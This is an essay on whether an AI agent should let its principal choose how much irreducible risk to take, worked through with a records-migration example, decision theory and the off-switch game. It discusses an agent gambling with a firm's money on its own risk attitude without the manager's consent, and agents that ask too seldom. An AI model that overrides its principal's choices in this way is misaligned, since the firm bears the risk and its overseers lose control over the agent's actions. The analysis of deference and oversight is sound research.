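# When an AI agent should let its principal decide how much irreducible risk to take

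## The argument and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as booking travel, writing and running code, sending messages, or managing files. Many of these tasks involve risk, which usually falls on the person or organisation that set the task. Researchers who study when an agent should stop and consult a human mostly treat the human as a source of information who can clarify a vague instruction or supply a missing fact. But an agent may also have reason to consult because how much risk to accept might be the human's choice, much as it is a patient's choice whether to have an operation, even when the human can't predict the outcome any better than the agent can. The question belongs partly to decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, and partly to the ethics of choosing on behalf of other people.

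### Moving the records

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to move its records from an old storage system to a new one, and the agent can take either a careful route or a fast one. The careful route costs £2,000 for certain. The fast route costs nothing with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it runs into faults that no one can foresee and that cost £18,000 to repair. Its expected cost, the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability, is 0.9 × £0 + 0.1 × £18,000 = £1,800. The fast route is therefore £200 cheaper on average, but it has a one in ten chance of costing nine times as much as the careful route.

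The fast route is a gamble, meaning that its outcome is uncertain but the possible outcomes and their rough probabilities are clear. Real agents seldom have such clear estimates. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran four large language models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The example sets this problem aside by assuming that the agent and the firm agree on the 0.1 probability and on what each outcome would cost.

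Here the firm is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency in law as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. AI developers use "principal" in nearly the same way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in which Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, applies the word to those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests count but who give no instructions.

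An agent can act on someone's behalf without acting under their control. If it takes the fast route because that is £200 cheaper on average, it is plausibly trying to serve the firm, even if the firm had no say in the gamble. Deference concerns control, and an agent defers when it lets the principal's decision or attitude determine what it does. If the manager who speaks for the firm says "take the careful route", a deferential agent takes it, even though it calculates that the fast one is cheaper on average.

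### What makes a risk irreducible

Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty that more data, thought or advice would shrink. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains however much anyone finds out. The agent can find out whether the new system accepts the old file format by reading the documentation, but for practical purposes it can't find out in advance whether a disk will fail halfway through the move.

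A bare probability hides the difference. Let $Y$ be whether a fault occurs, and let $\theta$ be whatever the agent does not know about the transfer tool. In this notation the standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues set out, reads

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \theta) + I(Y;\theta).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part, $H(Y \mid \theta)$, is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the agent learned $\theta$. The epistemic part is the mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$, which is how much learning $\theta$ would reveal about $Y$. Suppose one tool fails at random on a tenth of all moves. Another either always fails on records like these or never does, and the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to its always failing. The agent's forecast of failure is 0.1 for both tools, and the total uncertainty is about 0.47 bits for both. That uncertainty is all aleatoric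 for the first tool and all epistemic for the second, where one trial on a small copy of the records would remove it.

The distinction is less tidy than this suggests. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that vanishes with more training data, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the usual measure, mutual information. In Young's construction, a hidden fair coin fixes the label at one location, while all the training data come from another location, where the labels are unrelated coin flips. No amount of those data reveals anything about the hidden coin, but a single observation at the first location reveals it. Similarly, in the records case, the agent could learn nothing about an all-or-nothing tool used only by the fast route from ten thousand logs of moves by the careful route, but one trial run of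 the tool would remove the uncertainty. Whether someone can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends on which enquiries they can make.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on how finely one describes the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is deterministic given enough microscopic information and random only to someone who does not track that information. This is practical irreducibility, as distinct from the kind a physical theory itself might contain. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, likewise finds that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty shifts with the definitions and the class of models one chooses.

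None of this matters much for the question of deference, as long as the definition fits the purpose. For an agent making a decision, irreducible risk is the risk that remains after it and its principal have made every enquiry open to them. This includes practical randomness and facts that exist but neither party can discover. It excludes vague instructions. Lin and colleagues class an instruction with several valid readings as aleatoric, because the ambiguity lies in the task, but the remedy they list is to ask the user, and the answer removes the uncertainty. In the records example, the agent has read the documentation, tried a sample and questioned the manager, and there is still a one in ten chance of an £18,000 fault. An outside auditor could perhaps find the fault for £5,000, but that would not be worth paying when the careful route costs £2,000.

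### Two reasons to hand over a decision

Suppose the manager knows that a second copy of the records sits in another office, so a fault would cost £3,000 to repair, not £18,000. The agent has a reason to consult the manager because it does not know this. Asking lowers its estimate of the fast route's expected cost from £1,800 to £300.

Most of the technical literature is about this reason for deferring. Lin and colleagues match the response to the gap in knowledge, so that an agent asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous and looks up a fact or defers when it doesn't know the fact. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) contains a formal model in which a system can act, refrain or defer to a human, and deferring is optimal when the system is uncertain and the human is rational. If the system already knows what acting and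 refraining are worth, it gains nothing by deferring, because it can pick the better option itself. The same reasoning can also favour a human handing a decision to an AI system. Part of the framework in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) addresses when a human should delegate purely because the system's beliefs are more accurate.

Without the second copy, the manager has nothing to add, accepts the 0.1 and the £18,000, and wants the careful route. If the agent has a reason to comply, the reason cannot be that the manager forecasts better.

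*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) describes a familiar medical case of this kind. Bob has had a stroke and needs surgery to place a feeding tube, without which he will not get enough nutrition to survive. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses because he does not think the surgery is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor should not operate. He calls Bob's refusal structurally decisive, meaning that it excludes the medical considerations from the doctor's deliberation rather than outweighing them.

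Groll compares Bob with Carl, who needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly, but is confused and not competent to decide. Carl's surrogate might still do as Carl wishes, for instance because forcing the operation on him would do more harm than the tube would do good. The surrogate then weighs Carl's wish as one part of what is good for him and finds that it outweighs the rest. An agent would be treating the manager in the same way if it took the careful route because a quarrel with the manager would cost the firm more than £200. It might instead take the manager's decision as settling the matter, which is how the doctor should treat Bob. Only this second approach recognises the manager's authority, meaning the standing to settle something by deciding it, whether or not one knows best.

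Groll also explains why ignorance need not undermine authority of this kind. It makes no sense to tell an expert, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it," but it does make sense to tell someone with the right to give an order, "I know this will do no good, but your ordering it gives me a reason to do it." A manager who cannot foresee the fault may therefore still have the right to choose the route.

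Askell and Carlsmith ask for both kinds of consultation. Claude should seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. It should also respect a user's right to make decisions within their own purview. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix the bug the user's way.

The two reasons are easy to confuse, because the agent may not know the manager's attitude to risk, and her decision reveals it. The difference is clear when the agent can already predict her answer with confidence. It then has nothing to learn by asking, but it still needs to know whether her answer or its own preference should settle the matter.

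### The argument in five steps

The case for deference without superior knowledge runs as follows.

1. Some risk remains after all useful enquiry.
2. The values of the outcomes and their probabilities do not settle whether to take that risk.
3. A risk attitude must fill the gap.
4. When the stakes are the principal's, that attitude should be the principal's.
5. So the agent should follow the principal's decision, even when the principal knows no more than it does.

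Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) supports the second, less obvious premise with a medical choice that uses the numbers from the records example, but with years of life instead of thousands of pounds. One treatment would certainly shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise would not shorten it at all. The patient values every year equally. The risky treatment has the lower expected loss, 1.8 years, yet Thoma finds either choice intuitively rational. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research group Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, makes the same point about AI assistants. Nate and Kate both think that dinner at a fashionable restaurant is worth more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both put the chance of getting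 a table at the fashionable restaurant at about 50%, while a table at the mediocre one is certain. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, and Kate chooses the mediocre one. An assistant given only their rankings and the odds could not book correctly for both.

A risk attitude is, roughly, how much expected value someone will give up to narrow or widen the spread of outcomes. A manager who picks the careful route gives up £200 in expected value for certainty. An agent that only minimises expected cost also has a risk attitude, the risk-neutral one. Even if nobody chooses an attitude for the agent, training may have given it one. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports stable attitudes in some models, based on tests that had them steer a drone through wind, triage emergency patients and allocate investments.

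The fourth step doesn't quite establish the conclusion. Even if the agent should use the manager's risk attitude, an agent that already knew it could apply it without waiting for her decision. To conclude that the agent should follow her decision, the argument must also assume either that her decision is the best guide to her attitude or that the decision is also hers to make.

### Who disputes which premise

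Almost no one denies that some risk remains after enquiry. Young and others have addressed disputes about how to define and measure the remaining risk, but the premise holds under the practical definition above.

The claim that values and probabilities leave the choice open has serious opponents. Expected utility theory requires a rational agent to maximise the probability-weighted sum of utilities. If utility just measures how much the agent values each outcome, the theory requires risk neutrality about value, so the agent should take the route with the higher expected value. Thoma names Otsuka and Voorhoeve among the moral philosophers who understand the theory this way. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a different objection, that Kate does not value the two dinners as Nate does, because she also cares about being sure of a table. On that view values and probabilities do settle the choice,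 but only because her values include her attitude to risk, which an assistant would still have to find out. The third premise adds little to the second, because if values and probabilities leave both routes open, choosing one of them expresses some attitude to the risk.

Most of the disagreement is about whose risk attitude should govern the choice. Thoma distinguishes three views about someone choosing for another person. The chooser may use any reasonable risk attitude, including their own; must use one particular attitude, whoever the other person is; or must defer to the other person's attitude where they know it. Thoma quotes the philosopher Lara Buchak as saying that deference is what "we take ourselves to be required" to show, and Luc Bovens as saying that it is perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than for oneself. If Bovens is right, the agent could take the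 cautious option for a manager who would gladly have taken the risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues add two reasons against full deference. First, some attitudes to risk are unreasonable, and a self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit. Second, human agents often have some leeway. A financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but does not have to help him do it. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference is most plausible where an AI system represents its user, and much less clear where it is a tool for getting results. Thoma similarly suspects that the duty to defer is stronger for a proxy, who makes a choice the other person would ordinarily have made, than for a policy-maker. The records example is closer to the proxy's case, since the firm would have picked a route itself if it had not handed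 the job over.

Even Bob's case is a less secure foundation than it looks. Groll accepts that the doctor should leave Bob alone, but he argues that the appeal to authority has problems as an explanation of why overriding someone is wrong. He prefers an explanation in terms of sound judgement.

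## What a risk attitude is

The manager accepts that the fast route costs £1,800 on average and the careful route £2,000, and she still prefers the careful route. If her preference is just a mistake, the case for deferring to her looks much weaker. Decision theorists explain this preference in several ways, and they disagree about whether it can be rational.

### Curved utility

If an option $a$ has possible outcomes $o_i$ with probabilities $p(o_i)$ and utilities $u(o_i)$, the sum that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, tells people to maximise is

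$$EU(a) = \sum_i p(o_i)\,u(o_i).$$

The theory ranks options by this average alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues give an example with payoffs in units of utility. One coin flip wins 10 or loses 1, and another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so the theory ranks them as equally good, although most people would find the second one terrifying.

The theory does allow caution about money, because utility need not be proportional to money. If each extra pound of cost is worse than the last, a cost of £18,000 is more than nine times as bad as a cost of £2,000. A common way to model this is exponential utility, which gives a cost $c$ the utility $-e^{c/R}$. Here $R$ is a sum of money called the risk tolerance, and a larger $R$ makes the curve straighter. Someone with risk tolerance $R$ is nearly indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin flip that would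 win them $R$ or lose them half of $R$.

Suppose the manager's risk tolerance is £20,000. Paying nothing has a utility of $-1$, and paying £18,000 has a utility of $-e^{0.9}$, or about $-2.460$. The fast route is therefore worth

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2.460) = -1.146.$$

The careful route is worth $-e^{0.1}$, or about $-1.105$. This is higher, so she should take it. To express her dislike of the fast route in pounds, we can look for the sure cost that she would find exactly as bad. This is the gamble's certainty equivalent $C$, and it solves $e^{C/R} = 0.9 + 0.1\,e^{18{,}000/R}$, so

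$$C = R \ln\left(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{18{,}000/R}\right).$$

With $R$ at £20,000, $C$ is about £2,725, which is more than the £2,000 price of the careful route, so the manager should take the careful route. With $R$ at £100,000, $C$ is about £1,953, and the manager should take the fast route. The better choice changes at a risk tolerance of roughly £77,500. Two managers on either side of that figure could choose differently even if they agreed about all the probabilities and costs.

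It is less clear what the curve represents. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only with a curved utility function. If utility measures how much a person values each outcome, that curve is wrong for the second person. Many philosophers instead construct utility from a person's preferences, as whatever quantity her choices maximise on average. They can accept the curve without claiming that it describes the second person's feelings about money.

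Even on that reading, the curve implies implausible choices when the stakes are larger. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin: if someone refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, and her utility is concave throughout, she must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. The records example has the same problem. If an exponential curve explains why the manager chooses the careful route, her risk tolerance is below about £77,500. She would then refuse a coin flip that risked losing £54,000, no matter how much she could win, because the loss would lower her utility by more than any win could raise it. Few managers would refuse every such bet. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes Rabin's theorem as strong evidence that curved utility can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

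### Weighting the probabilities

Buchak's alternative keeps utility as a measure of how good the outcomes are and represents caution separately. Suppose a gamble has a worse outcome $x_1$ and a better outcome $x_2$, and the better one has probability $p$. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

$$REU = u(x_1) + r(p)\,[u(x_2) - u(x_1)].$$

The calculation starts from the worst case and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of its probability. This risk function never decreases, with $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. If $r(p) = p$, the formula reduces to expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, a 50% chance of improvement gets a weight of 0.25, so a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to someone who values money linearly.

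Let the manager value money linearly and have the risk function $r(p) = p^k$. The worst case of the fast route is a cost of £18,000, and there is a 0.9 probability of improving on it by £18,000. So

$$REU(\text{fast}) = -18{,}000 + 0.9^k \times 18{,}000 = -18{,}000\,(1 - 0.9^k).$$

Because utility is linear, the certainty equivalent is simply $18{,}000\,(1 - 0.9^k)$ pounds. At $k = 1$ the fast route is as bad as a sure cost of £1,800. At $k = 2$ it is as bad as a sure $18{,}000 \times 0.19$, or £3,420. The choice flips where this equals £2,000, which requires $0.9^k = 8/9$ and gives

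$$k = \frac{\ln(8/9)}{\ln 0.9} \approx 1.12.$$

That is a very slight departure from neutrality, since the manager only has to treat a 0.9 chance of escaping the fault as if it were a 0.889 chance. It also doesn't commit her to strange choices about larger sums. At $k = 1.12$ she would accept a coin flip with a possible loss of £54,000 once the prize exceeded about £63,000.

For gambles with more outcomes, the same procedure goes from the worst outcome to the best, weighting each step up by $r$ applied to the probability of doing at least that well. An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank. It reflects both the probability of that outcome and the probability of getting something strictly better (Easwaran 2026, *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*).

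A single number $k$ is probably too simple to describe real people's risk attitudes. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) cites results from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose subjects put a median cash value of $78 on a 95% chance of $100 and $14 on a 5% chance of $100. If those subjects valued money linearly, they were cautious about the likely win and bold about the unlikely one. No value of $k$ gives both answers, though a more complicated risk function could.

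### Caring about the chances themselves

Buchak holds that the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire, and instead describes how someone goes about achieving her aims. Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to accept. People who are averse to risk hedge their bets and turn down gambles, so they are trying to make the world fit their attitude, which is how Buchak herself describes desire. (Whether risk attitudes concern means or ends turns out to affect the case for deference.)

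Stefánsson and Bradley therefore let people value chances directly. The manager can assign a value to "a 10% chance of an £18,000 fault", and this need not be a tenth of the value she assigns to the fault. The orthodox theory requires it to be a tenth, which means that once she knows how the move turned out, she shouldn't care what the chances were. But she could be glad that nothing went wrong and still wish nobody had exposed the records to the risk. Stefánsson and Bradley don't think this makes her inconsistent. In their view, whether chances matter is a question about what to value, and consistency alone can't answer it.

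On this account, someone can have different attitudes to chances of different goods. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a professional gambler who cares only about average winnings in the casino but is extremely cautious about his health. Similarly, a firm might be risk-neutral about repair bills but very averse to a chance of leaking its customers' data, so an agent that learned the firm's attitude from one kind of choice could choose wrongly in another.

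The account also has an odd implication for irreducible risk, because it allows two gambles with the same 0.1 probability of failure to call for different choices. Suppose the manager values money linearly but finds a genuine 10% chance of the fault as bad as a sure cost of £2,400. She will pay £2,000 to avoid a transfer tool that fails at random on a tenth of moves. Now suppose she is offered the all-or-nothing tool instead, which has the same 0.1 probability of failure but which nobody can test. She faces either a certain fault or no chance of one. Averaging over the two gives an expected cost of £1,800, so she accepts this tool rather than pay £2,000 to avoid it. Many people have the opposite preference, for known chances over unknown ones. Stefánsson and Bradley can accommodate them by making the value of money nonlinear as well, but their theory still allows the two gambles to be treated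 differently.

Paul Weirich's simpler version, as Thoma describes it in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, counts an option's riskiness as bad in itself and adds that to the expected utility of its outcomes. The manager takes the careful route if avoiding the fast one's riskiness is worth more than £200 to her. In *Risk as a Consequence* (Weirich 2016), Weirich argues that whether an option's consequences should include everything a person cares about depends on whether the evaluation uses only that person's preferences or also uses independently defined probabilities and utilities.

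A defender of expected utility can get a similar result by describing the outcomes more fully, as the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) does. An £18,000 fault after the manager turned down a safe route may be worse for her than an £18,000 fault that she could not have avoided. If it is worse by more than £2,000, the fast route has an expected cost of over $0.1 \times 20{,}000$, or £2,000, and expected utility theory recommends the careful route. But if every outcome can include the gamble it came from, almost any pattern of choices will maximise expected utility under some description, so the theory rules out little.

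### The Allais choices

All of these models can explain why the manager takes the careful route, so that choice alone can't show which model is right. A better test is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In Buchak's version, someone first chooses between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, and gets nothing otherwise. Then she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people choose the chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain $1 million in the second.

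Each answer seems sensible, but no utility function allows both, however much it curves. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the utility of $1 million is 1, and the utility of $5 million is $v$, then the first answer requires $0.1v > 0.11$, so $v$ must be greater than 1.1. The second requires $1 > 0.89 + 0.1v$, so $v$ must be less than 1.1.

Risk-weighted utility can produce this pattern. Take $r(p) = p^2$ and let $v = 2$. In the first choice, the chance of $5 million is worth $0.1^2 \times 2 = 0.02$ and the chance of $1 million is worth $0.11^2 = 0.0121$. In the second choice, the gamble is worth $0.99^2 + 0.1^2 \times (2 - 1) = 0.9901$ and the certain million is worth 1. A convex risk function is necessary for this pattern but not sufficient, since with the same $r$ and $v = 5$ the gamble in the second choice would be worth more than the certain million.

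Most people care more about reducing the risk of getting nothing from 1% to zero than from 90% to 89%. Expected utility theory has to treat the two reductions alike, but Stefánsson and Bradley's theory and Buchak's don't have to. An agent that had fitted a utility curve to the manager's past choices could therefore predict her choices badly whenever one option had a guaranteed outcome.

None of this proves that the common answers are rational. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book, that a mismatch between the standard theory and what people do may be irrelevant to a theory of what they should do. It is also uncertain whether Buchak's theory captures the common answers. Someone who wins $1 million still doesn't know how her life will go, so the prize is not a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, reformulate the gambles to include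 that uncertainty, and on one natural formulation the version of the theory in Buchak's book is risk-seeking.

### Whether reason permits more than one attitude

Buchak argues that choosing means to one's ends involves three judgements: how much each end matters, how likely each action is to achieve it, and how far to give up a chance of something better in return for security. Expected utility theory allows only one answer about security, $r(p) = p$. Buchak sees no reason why rationality should require that answer when everyone accepts that rational people can differ about ends.

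The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* first defends the orthodox answer with a simple argument that a good decision rule should weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability. Buchak denies this, so defenders usually go on to appeal to axioms, conditions that any consistent set of preferences supposedly meets. The most relevant axiom here is independence, roughly the requirement that people ignore whatever two gambles have in common. In the Allais choices, both options in each pair share an 89% chance of the same result. Without that shared chance, the two choices are identical, so anyone who accepts independence has to answer both the same way.

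The axioms, if right, rule out the Allais answers but not the manager's choice, because someone with a smoothly curved utility function satisfies all of them. Zhao favours maximising expected value, but in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* he argues that it is badly mistaken to infer that we should maximise expected moral value from the fact that rational people maximise expected utility, since that utility only represents their preferences. The axioms imply risk neutrality about value only if we add that utility measures value. So the claim that values and probabilities leave the choice open doesn't depend on Buchak's theory.

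Zhao grants for the sake of argument that moderate risk aversion is permissible, but argues that it makes little difference in practice. He imagines a disease that threatens 1,000 people. The risky response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody, while the safe response saves exactly 400. Many people would choose the safe response if they faced the choice only once. But if officials face a hundred such outbreaks, always choosing the risky response has only about a 2.8% chance of doing no better than always choosing the safe one. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of that number, so in a long enough series almost everyone prefers the policy with the higher expected value. The choices don't have to be identical. Zhao then argues that each choice should follow the policy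 one prefers for the whole series, partly because someone who departs from that policy every time ends up with the series she didn't want.

How long the series has to be depends on how big the advantage is. For the records it is only £200 a move, so after a hundred independent moves there is still about a 30% chance that the fast route has cost more in total, and after a thousand about 11%. A manager with exponential utility never comes to prefer the fast route, however long the series. For independent moves the exponentials multiply, so at a risk tolerance of £20,000 a hundred moves by the fast route are as bad as a sure cost of a hundred times £2,725. Zhao's theorem excludes such curves, which he considers extraordinarily risk-averse. Over large sums they are, since this manager would rather lose £138,000 for certain than face a one in a thousand chance of losing £277,000. But her curve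 could have that shape over modest sums and a different one over large sums.

Zhao concedes that his argument doesn't apply to a choice with far higher stakes than all the others, or to someone with few choices left. It also requires the risks to be independent, which they aren't if a hundred moves share the same hidden defect. The argument is therefore strongest for a large firm, to which £18,000 is one small risk among many, and much weaker for a firm that a single bad move could ruin. Zhao also sets aside cases in which an option would breach a moral constraint, including constraints on imposing risks of harm on people. So if an agent wrongs the firm by gambling with its money without permission, his argument can't justify the gamble.

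Other arguments for neutrality are no more decisive. Stefánsson (2018), in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, considers someone who turns down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. He builds what he considers the strongest axiomatic argument that her refusal is irrational, and finds that it relies on an assumption that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should doubt. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, derives neutrality, at least for moral decisions, from evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for as well as by what it would cause. His argument also needs empirical assumptions that he considers plausible, and someone who rejects evidential decision theory need not accept its conclusion.

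The permissive view therefore seems better supported, though mostly because the arguments against it fall short. The case for it rests heavily on the intuition that someone like the manager isn't making a mistake. Its defenders also disagree about how much to permit. Buchak's formula can represent someone who considers only the best possible outcome, whereas Weirich allows different degrees of caution but no liking for risk.

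### If only neutrality is rational

If the critics are right that rational agents must be risk-neutral about value, the manager's values and the probabilities would settle the choice without her risk attitude. The second premise of the argument for deference would then be false.

An agent still couldn't just minimise the expected bill, because a manager who is risk-neutral about value may not be risk-neutral about money. If an £18,000 repair would put the firm out of business, it may be far more than nine times as bad as a £2,000 fee, in which case a risk-neutral manager would pay the fee. The agent might have to ask her how much harm the repair would do, but that is a fact about the firm, and once the agent knew it, it could work out the right route without her.

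The manager's authority would then be the only remaining reason to defer to her. Thoma notes that people who think only one risk attitude is rational still have to decide whether to apply it on someone's behalf or defer to the person's actual attitude. A manager may have the right to choose the careful route even if that choice is irrational, just as Bob may refuse his feeding tube even if his doctor thinks the refusal foolish. But the agent would then be deferring to what it had good reason to regard as an error, which requires a stronger claim about her rights than deferring to one of several reasonable attitudes.

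## Asking to learn and asking for a decision

When an agent asks the manager which route to take, it may be asking for information that would help it choose, or it may be leaving the choice to her. Decision theory can assign a value to the information. That value is zero once the agent has nothing left to learn, so any remaining reason to ask must be something other than gaining information.

### What an answer is worth

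The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from hearing the answer to a question before making it. With costs $c(a)$ for each option $a$, it is

$$V = \min_a E[c(a)] - E\big[\min_a E[c(a)\mid \text{answer}]\big].$$

The first term is the lowest expected cost available now, and the second is the expected cost of choosing after the answer arrives.

Suppose the manager is risk-neutral about money and somebody offers her a perfect forecast of the fault. Without it, her best option is the fast route, at an expected cost of £1,800. With it, she takes the fast route and pays nothing if no fault is coming, or takes the careful route and pays £2,000 if one is. Her expected cost is then 0.9 × £0 + 0.1 × £2,000 = £200, so the forecast is worth £1,600. A weaker test that caught half of all faults and never raised a false alarm would reduce her expected cost to 0.05 × £2,000 +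 0.05 × £18,000 = £1,000, making it worth £800.

Information has value in this sense only if it could change the choice. If a second copy of the records cuts the repair bill to £3,000, learning this corrects the agent's estimate but has no value to a risk-neutral manager, who would have taken the fast route anyway. It does have value to a manager with the risk function $r(p) = p^2$. For her, the fast route was as bad as a sure cost of £3,420. The second copy reduces that to 0.19 × £3,000 = £570, so she switches to the fast route.

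The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that $V$ is never negative, given some assumptions. The main ones, as Neth (2025) lists them in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, are that the person maximises expected utility, learns at no cost, and is certain to update her probabilities by conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule. Under these assumptions, whatever the answer is, she can still take the option she would have taken without it, so her best option given the answer is at least as good. Averaging over the possible answers preserves this inequality. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and Neth also credits Howard (1966) with a similar result. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes.

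In the records case, though, nobody can supply the forecast. The manager knows no more about the fault than the agent does, so her answer would leave the probability at 0.1 and the best route unchanged. Asking her about the fault therefore has no benefit, and it is worse than not asking if the interruption takes up her time.

An agent that asks only to reduce its uncertainty will therefore not ask here. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), for example, the agent follows its original algorithm when its situation is "familiar", meaning close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor for help. The hundredth move of the same kind is familiar, even if ten of the earlier ones ended in £18,000 repairs. An agent that seldom asks can be dangerous even when ignorance is the only problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for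 Help* (2024) proves that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of decisions, then in the worst case the agent is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe that some other policy would have avoided, because it has to guess wherever it has never asked. More learning is the remedy for that problem, but it would not help with the fault.

### When the manager's attitude is the unknown

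The manager does know how she feels about the gamble, which the agent may not. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the exponent $k$ in her risk function is 1 or 2. The fast route is as bad as a certain cost of £1,800 if $k$ is 1, and £3,420 if $k$ is 2.

If the two values are equally likely, the fast route has an average certainty equivalent of 0.5 × £1,800 + 0.5 × £3,420 = £2,610, so an agent that doesn't ask should take the careful route for £2,000. If it asks first, it takes the fast route for a neutral manager and the careful route for a cautious one, at an average of 0.5 × £1,800 + 0.5 × £2,000 = £1,900, so asking is worth £100. The same calculation gives the other rows.

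| Probability that $k = 1$ | Best route without asking | Average cost without asking | Average cost after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | careful | £2,000 | £1,900 | £100 |
| 95% | fast | £1,881 | £1,810 | £71 |
| 99% | fast | £1,816 | £1,802 | £14 |
| 100% | fast | £1,800 | £1,800 | £0 |

If $q$ is the probability that $k = 1$, the value of asking is the smaller of £200 × $q$ and £1,420 × $(1-q)$. It peaks at about £175 when $q$ is about 0.88, where the two routes look equally good to the agent, and then falls steadily to zero as $q$ rises to 1. If an interruption costs the manager £20 of her time, the agent should ask when it is 95% confident that $k = 1$, but not when it is 99% confident.

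These calculations average over the manager's possible attitudes, which a more cautious agent might weight differently. But any such method gives zero when the agent is certain of the manager's attitude, because it then has only one attitude to consider.

If the manager has the authority to choose the route, she keeps all of it however well the agent can predict her choice. The money is the firm's whether the agent is 50% or 100% sure of what she would say. If predicted agreement is not the same as consent, even a confident prediction can't replace an instruction from her. The agent still doesn't have to interrupt her before every move, since she could settle a thousand moves with one standing instruction.

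### The off-switch game

The best-known model of learning-based deference comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or presses the off switch. The action has utility $U$ for the human, and switching off has utility 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but has only a probability distribution over $U$. If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0, and the robot's incentive to wait is

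$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0).$$

The first term is the value the robot expects if the human lets good actions through and blocks bad ones. The second is the best it can expect if it decides alone. The difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either above or below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative value.

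Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's co-authors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob waits for Alice's decision, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5, so Rob still has a reason to wait, but only a small one.

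The records case fits the same formula. Let the action be the fast route, "off" be the careful route, and $U$ be how many pounds better the fast route is in the manager's own judgment. Then $U$ is 200 if $k = 1$ and −1,420 if $k = 2$. At even odds, $E[\max(U,0)]$ is 100 and $E[U]$ is −610, so $\Delta$ is £100, the same as the value of asking in the table. The other rows also match. The fault matters only through its effect on $U$, so the manager only has to know what the gamble is worth to her and doesn't have to foresee the fault.

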